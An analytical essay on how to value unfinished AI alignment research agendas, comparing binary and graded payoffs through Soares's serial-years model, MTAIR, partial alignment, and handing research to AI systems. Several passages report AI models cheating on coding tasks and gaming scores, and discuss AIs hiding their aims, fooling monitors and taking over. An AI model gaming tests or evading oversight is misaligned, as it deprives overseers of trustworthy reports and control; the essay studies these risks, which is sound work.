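Soares allows that support staff and like-minded colleagues might roughly double one leader's speed. Halving Slow's completion time raises its binary value from 0.50 to 2.23, slightly more than the unaided Fast series, although the same help would raise the Fast series to 4.52. If he is right, an agenda gains a lot from its first few helpers and almost nothing from a second leader.

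The usual reply is that nobody knows how long a path is. Suppose each vision is a search with a constant chance of success per unit of time and an average wait of 30 years. Then n independent searches have an average wait of 30/n years for the first success, the same as if all the researchers had worked on one vision and their efforts had added up perfectly. If the deadline is random with the same five-year mean, one search has a 14% chance of beating it, and six have a 50% chance.

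Both models are extreme. Soares himself says that real paths differ in length, so new people help somewhat but not in proportion to their number. Suppose every vision needs at least ten years of groundwork, followed by a search that takes 20 years on average. The chance of beating the deadline is then 2.7% with one vision and 9.7% with ten. Adding more visions cannot raise it above 13.5%, the chance that the deadline is more than ten years away. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long the groundwork takes and whether any path could be short.

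Another reply is that most research agendas lead nowhere, and people find out which only by trying them. Trying more agendas then raises the chance that at least one is any good. If each has an independent 5% chance, ten have about a 40% chance of including a good one. The expected value of the best result can rise almost in proportion to the number of agendas if results vary enormously in value, but it rises slowly if they vary less. Adding agendas doesn't shorten any path, so it helps only if the good path is short enough to finish before the deadline. The agendas also need to be independent, since ten that rely on the same assumption about how AI will work can all fail together.

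Wen and colleagues tested one form of this by giving nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the strong model is as good as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 in five days when each was assigned a different starting direction. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and scored almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

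That result supports spreading bets on a problem where a server can score each attempt, though the copies also shared code and findings, so they were building on each other's work too. The result is weaker evidence about Soares's visions, which take years and have no score. Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and the best method gave no significant improvement when the company tried it at production scale.

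### Checks before using a ranking

A fair comparison gives both agendas the same resources. If Slow needs ten people and Fast needs two, the money for one Slow team would fund five Fast teams. With equal follow-on projects, the five Fast teams are worth 10.2 under the binary payoff and 12.5 under the proportional one, far more than Slow under either. Returns would diminish sooner with five teams in one area, so these figures overstate Fast's lead, but ranking whole agendas can still obscure a large difference in value per person.

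The comparison should also cover the same period for both teams. Fast's values of 2.03 and 2.5 include its projects until the deadline arrives, while Slow's team stops at year 15. This matters little when the mean time to the deadline is five years. If Slow's team moves on to another agenda like the first, Slow is worth 0.52 and 3.33, and the break-even weight falls from 70% to 64%. When the mean exceeds 10.8 years, the uncorrected comparison puts Fast ahead even under the proportional payoff, but only because Slow's team has stopped working. If both teams keep working, Slow leads under that payoff by a factor of 1.33 whatever the mean.

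Whether to use the whole agenda or the margin depends on the decision, and the margin can mislead when a project needs a minimum number of people. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) describe a farmer with a field full of lumps of rock, each of which takes two people to lift. The first worker lifts nothing, so a farmer who considered only what each additional worker adds would never hire anyone. They say the farmer should work out what groups of different sizes could do. To divide the credit, they suggest the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Here it credits each of the two workers with half a lump. They add that calculating it for real charities takes far more information than anyone has.

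If Slow needs at least four people to make any progress, a funder who can pay for all four should use the whole-agenda figures. Someone deciding whether to join should consider how many others will be on the team. If there will be three and nobody else would take the fourth place, the whole value of Slow depends on their decision. If there will be eight, they should use the gain from finishing a little sooner.

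## When an unfinished agenda is worth nothing

Some modellers use the binary payoff because it is easy to write down. Others use it because they believe alignment research works that way, and their reasons are specific enough to check against a particular agenda.

### A race that an agenda wins or loses

*Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a 2021 series of posts, maps the disputed claims in arguments about AI catastrophe as a network of boxes and arrows. The team hoped to turn the map into software that takes probabilities as input. One part covers safety agendas, with Iterated Distillation and Amplification as the main example. In the amplification step, a person does more than they could alone by splitting a hard task among copies of an AI model. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to produce the same results directly. They then repeat both steps with the stronger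 model.

The MTAIR team counts this agenda as a success if it yields a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of high-level machine intelligence. That is the project's term for AI that can do almost all the economically relevant information work that people do, or learn it quickly. Three conditions must all hold:

- The research is ready before somebody builds such an AI without it.
- The method is competitive, so it costs a reasonable amount to train, performs well when it runs, and keeps working at any level of capability.
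- The training objective is "outer aligned", meaning that any model that does best on it is at least trying to do what its overseers want.

The team models the race by estimating the year in which the research will be sufficient, which depends on investment and luck. They allow for a "fire alarm" that might alert people and speed up safety research. They then compare the estimated year with the AI's arrival date, which makes the payoff binary.

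The MTAIR team used a binary payoff because they found degrees of success difficult to reason about, and they did not defend it as a true picture of research. They didn't know how to treat research that misses its goal but produces useful insights or helps other agendas, and they were unsure how researchers themselves think about it. They wanted to know, for every agenda, whether partial success would have any benefit. MTAIR therefore gives no reason to believe that the payoff from research really is binary.

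It does show how to describe a binary agenda so that others can estimate its value. The team made up an agenda with a 5% chance of a viable procedure within 5 years and a 10% chance within 20, rising to 20% and 30% with more resources. If we spread each period's chance evenly over that period and assume a constant hazard with a mean deadline of five years, the average probability that the deadline has not yet arrived is 0.63 over the first five years and 0.12 over the next fifteen. The chance of beating the deadline is then 0.05 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.12, or 3.7%. With more resources it is 13.8%. Nearly all of that gain comes from the higher chance of finishing within five years, although the imaginary researchers thought their work would be most valuable if the AI arrived in 10 to 30 years.

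Graded payoffs can also rest on an assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The paper assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises at a diminishing rate with time spent on safety research, and approaches 1 only if the research goes on forever.

In Gan's model, the regulator's hazard limit turns gradual progress into a pass or a fail. That limit is harder to meet if the regulator also limits delay. Even if the company puts all its computing power into safety research, it needs at least 17.2 months to get under the hazard limit, and the delay limit gives it at most 30. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no plan could satisfy both limits.

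### Soares's serial years

Soares gives an argument for the binary payoff that MTAIR lacks. In 2022 he was answering researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Different people can do 900 of those at the same time, in five-year chunks. That could mean 180 people for five years or, more realistically, 1,800 people for ten years if a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are four 25-year chunks, and extra staff can't shorten any of them.

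If AGI is 26 years away, the four long chunks can finish with a year to spare. But if someone's research brings AGI forward by two years, all four will still be unfinished when it arrives. Soares calls this a death sentence, even if the field completes all 900 parallel person-years in exchange.

He bases the long chunks on the history of science. He thinks it would have been hard to get general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without one researcher spending years alone rebuilding the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, and it can take a new generation, trained in those ideas but young enough to drop them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts that five years would be enough, however large the field.

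With the same numbers, other payoff curves give a different answer. Let q be the share of the 900 parallel person-years that the field would finish without the trade. The table shows value as a share of the full 1,000 person-years.

| How unfinished work counts | Value if the field keeps the two years | Value if it makes the trade | The trade is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts unless all 1,000 are done | 1 if q is 100%, otherwise 0 | 0 | never |
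| Each chunk counts once it is finished | 0.1 + 0.9q | 0.90 | 89% |
| Every person-year counts | 0.1 + 0.9q | 0.996 | 99.6% |

In the last row, 24 of the 25 serial years still count, so the trade loses four person-years and may gain hundreds. In the middle row, a serial chunk that is 24/25 done is worth nothing, as Soares supposes, but the trade still looks good unless the field would have finished almost nine tenths of the parallel work anyway. Losing two years is therefore fatal because the 1,000 person-years make up a single product that is useless with any part missing, not because of the long chunks alone.

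Counting person-years probably undervalues the serial work, which is harder to replace. If serial work accounts for half the value under the proportional payoff, the trade is better when q is below 96%. If it accounts for nine tenths, the trade is better when q is below 64%. The trade is worse for every q only if serial work accounts for more than 96% of the value.

The assumption of a fixed date also matters. If AGI instead arrives with a constant hazard and a mean of 26 years, and the trade brings every possible date forward by two years, the chance that the serial work finishes in time falls from 38% to 35%. Even under a binary payoff, the trade would then be worth making if the parallel work otherwise had less than about a 93% chance of being ready.

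With a mean deadline of five years, the chance of getting 25 years is only 0.7%, and losing two years cuts it to 0.45%. Soares's own median was shorter than "decades", but he expects more time in the cases where humanity succeeds. Planning for those cases fits a binary payoff. A long agenda fails if the deadline comes early, whatever anyone does, so its supporters plan for a late one.

Someone who replied to Soares asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, alignment researchers who speed up only the parallel part of AI development would barely bring AGI closer. The same person guessed Soares would answer that AGI needs few new ideas, if any. Progress since then fits that answer better, because companies have made a lot of progress by scaling up and refining the systems they already had.

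If research can't finish in time and extra people can't speed it up, the remaining option is to delay the deadline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) focused on the mathematical foundations of agents from 2013. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for stopping the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Clara Collier reports in her critical review, *More Was Possible* (2025), that they would ban owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

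### A partly aligned AI and a partly finished agenda

Yudkowsky and Soares don't see alignment as all-or-nothing. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website, they write that an AI's alignment doesn't have to be perfect to produce an excellent future, and that skilled engineers could in principle build in some tolerance for error. But they think a partly aligned superintelligence would still probably be catastrophic.

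*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that partial success at alignment could be worth nothing because alignment has more than one dimension. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time in training doesn't necessarily have 95% of human values. An AI with only some human values also differs from one that has all of them but gives them a low weight. The low weight might still leave people a pleasant corner of the universe, but a missing value could ruin everything. The article gives the example of a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would repeat the same best day forever. It doesn't predict that particular outcome, because engineers who could get so close could probably also stop the AI until they had finished.

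They also consider an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is that free people should get what they want. Spending a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference might not be enough, because the AI could interpret it in many ways, for example by granting every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity, or by counting nematodes as people. Its other preferences would also distort this one, just as people who wanted to preserve nature would probably edit it because they dislike suffering.

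This argument concerns what a finished AI would do with the values it has. Unfinished research can be more or less useful than that outcome suggests. If an agenda aims to give an AI every human value, one at a time, but stops after seven of ten, and a developer builds an AI with only those seven, the argument applies directly and the unfinished agenda is worth nothing.

By contrast, a half-finished agenda for detecting an AI's lies might produce a detector that catches half of them, and developers could then refuse to deploy that AI. This would reduce the danger without making any AI partly aligned. Conversely, researchers could finish an agenda and still produce a partly aligned AI, if the end product controls only one aspect of behaviour.

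Defending a binary payoff with the partial-alignment argument therefore also requires assuming that the agenda helps only by shaping the values of a very powerful AI. This assumption is plausible for a theory of how to specify goals, but much less plausible for monitoring, testing or security.

### Does the end product need every part?

An agenda is binary only if its end product fails when any part is missing. Researchers can check this by imagining the product without each part in turn. Suppose an agenda has four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready. If the product needs all four, it has a 41% chance of working, but if each part delivers a quarter of the value by itself, the agenda keeps 80% of its value on average.

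Soares's toy model assumes that the product needs every part. The best reply came from a commenter who questioned this assumption and found the model persuasive only if success means a comprehensive theory of alignment. A craft without such a theory might be good enough to align AI up to some level of capability, and each generation of aligned AI could then help people extend the craft to the next. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It requires the craft to stay ahead of capabilities, which would probably take coordination among developers.

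Yudkowsky, who is on Soares's side, has said that he would accept a powerful AI that completed some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Success by that standard doesn't require a perfect theory, but he still thinks humanity is far from achieving it. He adds that anyone who made extinction less than nearly certain could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort. This implies that the chance of survival stays close to zero for most of the research and then jumps. If he is right, a craft that is nearly good enough is worth almost nothing. The commenter's argument requires the craft to be good enough at each stage, so the two disagree about how good it must be to reach the jump for the next generation of AI.

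Another reply to Soares was that engineering parallelises much better than mathematics, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could work on it at once after somebody finds the framework. This defence is hard to reconcile with the toy model. If the parallel work has to wait for the framework, the research takes 25 years plus at least five, which misses a deadline 26 years away even without the trade. Soares's numbers work only if most of the parallel research can start before the theory exists, and such research may also be useful without the theory.

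The philosopher William MacAskill objects to asking whether present work is sufficient. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40% and favours many measures that each help a bit. He asks how anyone can be so confident that everything short of a global moratorium makes no meaningful difference, even in expectation. Another commenter replies by asking how small measures add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone.

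MacAskill's argument about agendas is the stronger one in this exchange. The field as a whole can do too little research even if no single agenda is worthless, and nobody can say how much research is enough.

### Can anyone check or use a part alone?

A part of an agenda has some value if people can use it, or at least find out whether it works, before the rest exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that researchers can't properly check the methods that matter most. Researchers can safely experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on AIs strong enough to do it. They compare this to testing Bob, a co-worker, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can still beat Bob up, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

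Tricking a weak AI into believing it could seize power doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that falls for the trick is different from one that doesn't. Researchers could try to account for the difference with a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. But nobody could test that theory under real conditions until everyone's life depended on it being correct.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, rejects the sharp line between before and after in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. In the analogy with Bob, Bob would be mayor of a real town, then governor of a province, and he would have to hide his intentions perfectly at every stage. At each step, researchers only have to carry their lessons over to the next model. Barak thinks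 that if alignment were failing, the world would see increasingly large accidents well before an AI could kill everyone. Collier similarly argues that the claim that humanity gets one try depends on superintelligence being so unlike present AI that we can learn nothing about it by studying present AI.

A reply to Barak on the same page was that continuity changes less than he thinks, because at some point a failure kills people before they can learn from it, and methods have to work across that point however gradually AI approaches it. According to the book's website, the book's argument also doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow.

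Another commenter worried more specifically that AIs might become able to hide their aims reliably at a much lower level of capability than they would need to take over. Researchers could then study scheming only in AIs too weak to hide it reliably, but their methods would have to work on AIs up to the level where takeover becomes possible. AIs that hide their aims badly may also differ in important ways from AIs that hide them well.

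This last argument is strong, but it applies only to some agendas. A method for catching failures that an AI deliberately hides may pass every available test and still be useless. Partial results against failures that an AI has no reason to hide, such as deleting a user's files by mistake, are easy to check, and developers can use them immediately. What an agenda is meant to prevent therefore matters more for the second test than whether the work is theoretical or empirical.

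The MTAIR team had difficulty modelling research whose partial results are useful. Transparency tools, which read a model's internal computations, could let developers recognise a bad system and try again, and several other agendas rely on them. The team had given each agenda its own largely separate path to success, and concluded that this structure suited transparency research poorly. Parallel work, which many people can do at once, can also help serial work directly. A commenter on Soares's model pointed out that researchers may need the results of parallel work to learn which long theoretical projects are worth doing.

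### Does the guarantee come only with the last step?

Some products, such as proofs, give no assurance until they are complete. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from physics. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and threaten destruction if it fails. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed a thousand tests, and want to launch. The delivery would fail because Newton's laws break down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be a few small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

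The physics was nearly finished if measured by its successful predictions, but relying on it would have been fatal. Unfinished work can therefore have negative value if it persuades people to go ahead, and none of the usual payoff curves include this possibility. With a mean deadline of five years, Slow has a 95% chance of being unfinished when the deadline arrives. If it then caused half a unit of harm, its binary value would fall from 0.50 to about 0.02.

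The best objection comes from people who share Soares's outlook. One of them replied to a sceptic that nobody can deduce from axioms that a given AI system is aligned, and that the vast majority of mathematical work on alignment doesn't try to. It aims to understand how alignment works, and theorems about simpler, more abstract questions are steps towards that. An agenda of this kind has no last step that suddenly provides a guarantee.

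That weakens the case for treating a long theoretical agenda's payoff as binary, but it doesn't make the payoff proportional. If Soares is right that researchers often have to replace a field's early concepts, the first decade of theory may contribute little and the last few years most of the value. The late-rising S-shaped curve fits this pattern better. On that curve, Slow ranked above a single Fast project when the mean deadline was five years, but not when it was two.

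A failed agenda may also have value. A researcher who studies how to align AI built on the brain's learning algorithms described two acceptable results to the MTAIR team. One was a plan that lets programmers reliably set such an AI's motivation. The other was showing that no such plan exists, which would give people a reason to discourage that kind of AI. The only way the researcher knew to pursue the second result was to try for the first and fail, which might make the obstacles clearer. If so, ten years of failed attempts would be worth something even if they never came close to a working plan.

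### How sure a funder has to be

An agenda has to pass all three tests to be binary, so small doubts about each test add up. Suppose a funder gives Slow a 90% chance of passing each test and treats the tests as independent. Slow then has a 73% chance of passing all three. If failing any test puts Slow on the proportional curve, that curve gets a weight of 27%, far above the 7% that Slow needs to match a Fast team that stops after one project. To prefer Fast, the funder would have to be about 98% sure that Slow passes each test.

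The follow-on projects of a realistic Fast team raise the break-even weight to 30 to 55%, so the funder could prefer Fast while only 77 to 89% sure of each test. The tests also overlap, since a part that people can use alone is often one the end product could do without. If a funder's doubts about the tests tend to be right or wrong together, the chance of passing all three is higher than 73%.

An unfinished agenda that fails a test need not earn full proportional credit either. If Slow failed one and earned only half of that credit, its weight in the example would drop from 27% to about 14%. That still puts Slow ahead of a single Fast project, but not ahead of a team that keeps finding good new Fast projects.

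## When unfinished work keeps some of its value

An agenda with graded payoffs leaves something useful behind if it is unfinished at the deadline. It may leave tools, results that other teams need, evidence that an approach fails, trained people, or a starting point for AI researchers. These arrive at different times, so each implies a different payoff curve.

### Tools and results

Some agendas produce tools that developers can use before the rest of the work is finished, such as tools for reading a model's internal computations. A few large tools released years apart give a milestone payoff, while many small ones released steadily give a nearly proportional payoff.

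Ways of measuring alignment failures are also tools, and AI is making them more valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The AIs invented training methods, tried them on small open models and kept what raised the score. On all ten failures, their top method also improved results on a benchmark they never saw.

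Each of those failures already had several benchmarks. Without a benchmark, the AIs have nothing to work towards, and people still have to decide what is worth measuring, as frmsaul notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) concludes that if we expect automated experiments to be plentiful, it becomes more important to specify good targets for them. If Slow's theory produced a sound measure of trustworthiness in year 5, AI researchers could start improving results on it at once. If that milestone were worth half a unit, Slow would be worth as much as a single Fast project.

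When only another agenda can use a result, its payoff comes later. Suppose Slow proves a theorem in year 3, and another team needs two more years to turn it into a training method. With a mean deadline of five years, the theorem has a 55% chance of being finished in time, but the training method has only a 37% chance. However, several projects can build on one early result, and further projects can build on those. An agenda can therefore gain value faster than the proportional curve if its early results have many users, while an agenda with a single user has a delayed milestone payoff.

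### Dead ends and trained people

Showing that an approach can't work saves other people from trying it. Researchers usually publish only their successes, but Wen and colleagues point out that AI researchers record every failed attempt by default, in logs that later researchers can search.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a benchmark from documented failures, including medical practices that later trials overturned and psychology findings that other laboratories could not reproduce. The benchmark scores an AI on whether it proposes an idea that researchers have already tried and abandoned. A similar record of failed alignment ideas would let an unfinished agenda have some value even if it never came close to its goal.

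A team can't plan when it will discover an obstacle. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Slow's approach is impossible, that the team would take five years on average to find this out, and that the discovery would be worth 1 unit to everyone else. With a mean deadline of five years, the team has an even chance of finding the obstacle in time if it exists, so the possible discovery adds 0.25 units of expected value. If the figure of 10 units for the end product already allows for the chance of failure, Slow's binary value rises from 0.50 to 0.75, just above Fast's 0.67. The expected payoff from the discovery rises fastest at the start. The evidence is worth this much only if others would have tried the same approach, and if it does more than show that one team failed.

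People learn most in their first few years on a problem, so the value of training also grows quickly at first and then levels off. Trained people may be especially useful near the deadline. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, expects a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and AI companies want human experts to supervise the agents.

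Training rarely changes which agenda ranks higher, though, because Fast's team learns too. If each team gains skills worth 0.2 units after two years, both agendas gain 0.13. Training helps Slow relative to Fast only if Slow's researchers learn something rarer or more useful.

### Handing an agenda to AI researchers

Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025) defends agendas that people could not finish for decades, even if the deadline is near, because unfinished work can guide AIs that do research later. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to pursue. Nesov thinks this matters most for theoretical work, such as the mathematical study of agents and decisions, because it has fewer short-term uses.

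In this sense, handoff includes cases where people still check the AIs' work. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, to mean the point when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. He distinguishes this from an earlier stage, when AIs can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. AIs need to reach only the earlier stage to continue an unfinished agenda.

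The value of a handoff is a product:

value = V × (chance that someone has AIs work on the problem) × (chance that people can trust the work) × (gain from the human start).

The gain is the average share of the end product that the AIs deliver when people have begun the work, minus the average share they would deliver otherwise, since the AIs might have solved the problem without help.

Charbel-Raphaël, who also replied to Nesov, agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Time spent on deep theory can't go to work on today's systems or on policy. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected that theorists might favour the handoff argument because it justifies what they already do.

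### Will anyone run the agenda?

Jurkovic replied that an agenda must be one the people or AIs in charge will choose. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect it, their AI researchers are unlikely to pursue it, and the human work will probably have been wasted. He concluded that researchers should put more effort into building their credibility and a widely accepted explanation of how their agenda would help.

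John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had picked the wrong decision-makers. He argued that no company has kept a big lead for long, so people outside the companies can prompt nearly the best models to work on any agenda they like, provided they are skilled at using AI researchers. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies do have a lasting advantage in computing power. He expected that once AI can automate research, they will use more of that power on their own projects than they sell, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth replied that at least five companies have plenty of computing power and outsiders need only one of them to sell access. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold alignment research back.

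Thane Ruthenis described how public access might end. Companies could stop selling their best models once those models become too useful for cyberwarfare, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress sped up enough, a 90-day lead could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released four years apart.

The cost of AI research so far supports Wentworth's view. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of work by AI researchers, and Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour. A theoretical agenda would need fewer experiments than either project.

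Some evidence also supports Ruthenis. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders may therefore be able to buy the models without knowing the best ways to use them. But the gap is still far from the one Ruthenis imagined. At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a 90-day lead equals about six months of progress at the old pace.

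Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's September figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, and Claude models produced the ratings.

Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training does, so this share is a poor measure of effort.

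The type of agenda also matters. Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate experiments first, because this takes much the same skills as automating their work on more capable AI. Theory is harder to automate because it has no reliable signal of progress. A 30% chance of being taken up seems reasonable for Slow if it has well-known supporters, and 10% if it doesn't.

### Can people trust the work?

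Some commenters who replied to Nesov doubted that the AIs would be trustworthy. Haiku wrote that AI is misaligned and becomes harder to correct as it gets more powerful. Kajus accepted Nesov's reasoning but said it depends on whether people can trust the future AI, a big "if".

AIs that do research can mislead people without meaning to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research is full of tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. Training an AI to win human approval on such tasks leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be weaker evidence than they seem. In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these, but in alignment a company might deploy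 a dangerous system because of them before that happens.

Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate research fairly well if experiments or formal proofs can test it, and that AIs doing this research could then help people evaluate other kinds. He is less confident about conceptual research, which people test mainly by thinking about it.

The evidence so far fits this distinction. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 methods, and most of those cases were attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same method. But the AIs were working towards a numerical score, with a monitor reading their code and a hidden test at the end. In Anthropic's own tests, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete.

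Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a much higher figure for trust, a chance of over 90% that AIs would successfully manage the risks if people start with good enough AIs and have a lead of about a month over rivals. This estimate leaves out much of the problem, because it requires AIs that are already well aligned and competent at work that nobody can check. The essay also warns that a rushed handover carries huge risks.

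Slow's proofs about trustworthy agents are easy to trust because software can check them, but software can't check whether the definition of "trustworthy" is the right one. A 50% chance of trust seems fair for the whole agenda. Slow's team could raise that chance by using the early years to agree on definitions and on tests that a correct answer would have to pass. Raising it to 70% would make the handoff worth 40% more.

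Untrustworthy work can also do harm if it convinces a company that a dangerous system is safe. Companies will automate alignment research whether or not Slow exists, so most of that harm would happen anyway, and only the extra harm that Slow causes should be subtracted.

### Does a human start help?

To test this, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, gave each idea to one run, and compared these runs with 30 others in which the AIs chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

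Human research may still have helped the AIs, because they all read a survey of published work first. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the AIs closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. This is weak evidence, since there was only one run of each kind, but it suggests that the AIs benefit from existing research even when they don't need anyone to pick their next idea.

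Human direction mattered more when the AI had to choose the goal. Li and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a hard but fair benchmark for research agents. When the agent worked alone, its benchmark was so easy that the same model scored 90 out of 100. With a one-sentence human brief, the agent built a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, and the model scored 84. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the sources, the score fell to 44, and the benchmark still passed its quality checks. Li and colleagues had only one run without human help, and they expect these results to change as models improve.

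Detail doesn't always help. Wen and colleagues got better results by giving each AI a vague direction than by supplying a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and AIs that committed to them wasted their time.

A human start therefore seems to add little when the AIs can tell from a score what works, and more when someone has to decide what to aim for. Slow's remaining work is mostly of the second kind, which makes a human start more useful but also makes the results harder to trust.

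Charbel-Raphaël suggested that the gain might be negative. If current theory is mistaken, giving it to AIs could entrench bad ideas. Some evidence suggests that AIs follow the existing literature closely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy built on one earlier approach. For two other failures, however, the AIs switched methods when a different one scored better. Bad ideas are therefore most likely to persist in agendas without a score, such as Slow.

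### Slow at year 5

Suppose that AIs able to continue Slow arrive in year 5, when the team has done a third of the work, and that developers then wait for a period, called the window, before building anything that would make further alignment results useless. Redwood Research suggests that AIs only as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast. If they did Slow's work 30 times as fast as the human team, they would need four months to finish it, or six months to do it from scratch.

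If the window has a constant hazard and a mean of six months, the AIs have a 51% chance of finishing in time if they start from five years of human work, and a 37% chance without it. The human work adds only about 15 percentage points, and with a constant hazard it can't add more than 15, whatever the AIs' speed or the average window. A longer window makes the AIs more likely to finish with the human work, but also more likely to finish without it.

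The gain is larger if the AIs might never have thought of Slow's approach. If they would find an equally good one only half the time, their chance without the human start falls to 18%, and the gain is 33 points. With a 30% chance that someone runs the agenda and a 50% chance that people can trust the work, the handoff is worth

10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.5 units.

The proportional payoff would give a third of 10, or 3.3 units, at the same date. The handoff therefore corresponds to a partial-credit weight of 15%. The table shows how much the result depends on the three guesses.

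| View of the handoff | Someone runs it | People can trust it | Gain from human start | Value in units | Equivalent partial-credit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10% | 30% | 15 points | 0.05 | 1% |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 33 points | 0.5 | 15% |
| Hopeful | 60% | 80% | 50 points | 2.4 | 72% |

The break-even weight was 7% against a single Fast project and 30 to 55% against a team with realistic follow-on projects. If the three factors were equal, each would have to be about 29% for a weight of 7%, 46% for 30%, and 57% for 55%.

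If wrong ideas set the AIs back as much as good ones help, a 30% chance that Slow's ideas are wrong lowers the middle estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. A 50% chance lowers the handoff's expected value to zero.

Under the middle guesses, the AIs could also arrive at any time, again with a mean of five years. If the handoff is worth nothing in the first year, before the team has described its agenda clearly, it adds 0.40 to Slow's binary value, for a total of 0.90. This is more than the value of a single Fast project (0.67) but less than that of a Fast team with follow-on projects and logarithmic returns (1.2 to 1.8). Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold cut would make Slow worth 1 unit, and the ranking would be the same. The closeness of the two figures for Slow is little evidence for either, since both rest on guesses.

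Under the same assumptions, the payoff jumps early and then climbs slowly. The gain from the human start is about 18 points as soon as the AIs know which approach to take, and it reaches 24 points in year 2, 33 in year 5 and 53 in year 10. Someone who funds theory mainly for the handoff should therefore probably pay for several agendas to reach a clear statement of the problem and approach, rather than for one to reach year 10. But the agendas would compete for the AIs' time, so each additional one would add less.

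### Judging research by its limit case

Some people would give most of these partial results no credit because none of them would work against an infinitely capable AI. On this view, research on monitors is a waste of time because a monitor will eventually face an AI that can fool it.

Monitors can also be AI systems and can improve as the technology does, so it is a mistake to assume the strongest possible attacker while leaving the defender unchanged. What matters is how the two compare at each stage. Security engineers rarely expect to build something unbreakable, so they try to make attacks harder and combine several imperfect defences. RSA, a widely used encryption method, has been very useful even though nobody has proved that it is unbreakable.

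Judging agendas this way also excludes work for situations short of superintelligence. For example, several AIs of similar ability might check one another, or an AI might be superhuman at designing weapons but ordinary at everything else. Researchers who plan only for a superintelligence get little feedback, because nobody knows what kind of system it will be.

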